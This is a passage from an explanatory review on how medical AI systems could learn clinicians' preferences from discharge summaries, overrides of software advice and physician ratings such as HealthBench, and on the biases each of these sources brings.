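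The method compares stays with one another, so an exaggeration that affected every summary equally would mostly cancel out, but one that varied between doctors, or between deaths and survivals, would not. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may inherit biases from documentation. Their three clinicians could not have detected these biases, because they read the same summaries and did not see what happened at the bedside.

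### What an override adds

A treatment record shows what a doctor did but not which alternatives the doctor considered. If software recommends one treatment and the doctor gives another, the record contains both options. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these overrides to learn what clinicians prefer. A changed dose is especially informative because it also shows whether the clinician thought the recommended dose was too high or too low.

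Suppose the software recommends that a primary care clinician start a certain drug for heart failure, and the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The proposal distinguishes five reasons for an override, and only one of them, judgment, is direct evidence about the reward:

| Type | Example of a reason | What the system should revise |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has admitted to not taking their medication | Its description of the patient |
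| Judgment | The clinician has the same facts but disagrees | The reward |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its description of the clinic |
| Capability | The clinician has never started this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

Clinicians don't usually label their overrides by type, so a program has to infer the type from what they did instead, their past overrides, their colleagues' responses and any reason they gave.

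The proposal handles differences in reliability by giving each clinician a skill level κ between 0 and 1 for each kind of decision:

P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = σ((β₀ + β₁κ) · [R(a′) − R(r)])

Here r is the recommendation, a′ is what the clinician did instead, and σ turns the difference in reward into a probability. This is the noisy-choice formula again, and more skilled clinicians choose the better option more reliably. The fitting procedure also gives their decisions more weight.

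Singh and colleagues want to avoid what they call *suppression bias*. For example, 35 of 50 clinicians might refer patients because they lack experience with a drug, while the 15 skilled clinicians prescribe it. A system that weights all 50 equally would learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug.

Whether the correction works depends on β₀ and β₁, and the proposal doesn't say what their values should be. Suppose κ is 0.2 for the inexperienced clinicians and 0.9 for the skilled ones, β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 1. The multiplier β₀ + β₁κ is then 0.7 for the inexperienced group and 1.4 for the skilled one. It enters the calculation twice, in the formula and in the weight, so each clinician's influence on which option wins is proportional to its square. The totals are 35 × 0.49 ≈ 17 for referral and 15 × 1.96 ≈ 29 for the drug, so the system correctly favors the drug. If β₀ is 2 and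 β₁ is still 1, the totals are 169 and 126, and the system still wrongly favors referral.

Estimating κ is also difficult. The program estimates a clinician's skill from how well the current reward predicts that clinician's choices, then refits the reward with more weight on the clinicians rated as skilled. A clinician who is right when most colleagues are wrong will therefore lose influence, as in the pruning method for low blood pressure. Singh and colleagues recognize the circularity and would reject a reward that favors actions associated with worse patient outcomes. They add that this check requires careful causal analysis and warn that the weighting would amplify any bias that skilled clinicians share.

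Singh and colleagues propose a framework and report no results. The framework grew out of work on a single platform, and they say validation is underway.

### Unread alerts and payment rules

Many overrides may involve no judgment. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Suppose a doctor tired of alerts receives 100 recommendations for a useful drug, dismisses 90 unread, considers the other ten and accepts nine. The data will show 91 rejections, only one of which reflects a judgment about the drug.

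None of the five types covers overrides made out of habit or without reading the alert. Labeling these as workflow does little harm because the program then discards them, but if it labels them as judgment, they count fully against the drug. Unthinking agreement causes the opposite error, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them seems to endorse whatever the software already suggests.

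Payment rules also influence overrides. When a clinic earns money for each visit, referring the patient to a cardiologist is profitable. The proposal lets the reward depend on the payment contract, so the reward combines the patient's interest with the clinic's.

Singh and colleagues argue that systems should learn from clinics whose payment depends on results, such as bringing a patient's blood pressure under control within a year. This probably brings the clinic's interests closer to the patient's. But a clinic paid this way has little financial reason to help a patient who can't reach the target. Comparing clinics with different contracts could show how much payment matters, although their clinicians tend to differ in skill too.

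### Asking physicians to grade answers

Physicians can also state their standards directly. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests language models on medical conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria written by physicians, each of which adds or subtracts up to 10 points. The points show what physicians say matters more, separately from their treatment decisions. For example, a physician might award 8 points for urging emergency care and 2 for plain language.

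*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement is weaker than this suggests, because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases. The judgments were yes or no, so they don't show whether physicians agree on how many points a criterion deserves, and it is those points that express their preferences.

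Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Missing information mattered more, with graders disagreeing in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out details that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.4% where the medical question itself was uncertain and 13.2% where neither problem arose. Some apparent differences in standards may therefore be different guesses about missing facts. But these three categories of case explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the rest comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

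Newer collections cover more clinical work. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) combines 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. In many of its tasks, physicians grade a diagnosis or the reasoning behind it, so the scores probably reveal more about skill than about preferences.

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used physicians' ratings to train models. For each of 7,034 medical questions, three physicians chose the better of two answers. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, whereas random choices would be unanimous on 25%. A language model then drafted criteria to explain the majority's choice, one physician suggested changes, and another checked them. Training on the results raised a small model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%.

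The language model that drafted the criteria may have had a large influence on them. The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on the project. If that includes all the choosing, revising and checking, they spent an average of just over five minutes per question, or about a minute for each physician's task. They accepted 75% of the sets of criteria in the first round.

Physicians also agreed only 60% to 64% of the time with the ordinary users who had originally rated the answers, so a model trained on physicians' ratings may not give patients the answers they prefer. Templin and colleagues simulated a program that combines both groups' views and found that it relied more on the community as physicians' feedback became more biased. With real ratings, it is much harder to know how biased each group is.

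### What doctors say and what they do

Physicians don't always meet the standards they apply to others. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT‑5.5 Instant's answers higher and found that the physician-written answers more often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context. The writers may simply have overlooked the warning signs, but an analyst who learned goals from their answers would conclude that physicians care less about those signs than their ratings imply.

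Feedback can help distinguish doctors' lapses from their goals. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, people trained to act as patients visited clinics without identifying themselves. After clinicians received feedback, their odds of omitting an expected step fell by a third, and their odds of recording something they hadn't done fell by about a quarter. If feedback alone changes what doctors do, their earlier behavior was a poor guide to their goals. However, clinicians omitted cancer screening more often after the feedback.

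Stated views can also predict practice. In the study by Cutler and colleagues, doctors' answers about imaginary patients explained much of the regional variation in end-of-life spending. None of these researchers asked doctors to rank their goals and then watched the same doctors treat patients, which would be a more direct test. Even then, a gap between stated goals and practice would need explaining, because a doctor who says prevention matters but rarely discusses it may be short of time or may only be giving the expected answer.

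### Combining the evidence for one patient

The three sources have different strengths and weaknesses:

| Source | Bias it reduces | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | Treating a doctor's mistakes as goals | Hindsight, billing, self-protection and the researchers' choice of scale |
| Overrides | Guessing which alternative the doctor considered | Unread alerts and deference to the software |
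| Ratings | Lawsuits, payment and time pressure in real care | Judging without a patient or consequences, and the influence of drafted criteria |

Because these biases differ, combining sources can reveal more than any one of them. For example, the three doctors who all test at a 2% risk, but for different reasons, would all test a patient whose true risk is 3%. Suppose software shows each doctor the 3% figure and advises against the test. Separately, each doctor reviews, without seeing a risk figure, a similar case in which a colleague didn't test.

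| Doctor | Tests the patient unaided | Overrides the advice | Criticizes the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, no fear of suits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubles the odds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Half the weight is fear of a suit | Yes | Yes | No |

The doctor who doubles the odds accepts the advice because a 3% risk is below the 3.9% at which that doctor would want to test. The same doctor criticizes the colleague because the risk seems to be 5.8% without the figure. The doctor who fears lawsuits overrides the advice but doesn't criticize the colleague, because a reviewer can't be sued over the case. Notes would help less here, since all three doctors could write that they were worried about missing the disease.

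This works only if doctors believe the risk figure and set aside their legal worries when they review a colleague's work. Both assumptions are doubtful. The Danish doctors who judged suspected urinary infections discounted an AI tool's results, and doctors can come to see defensive testing as good care.
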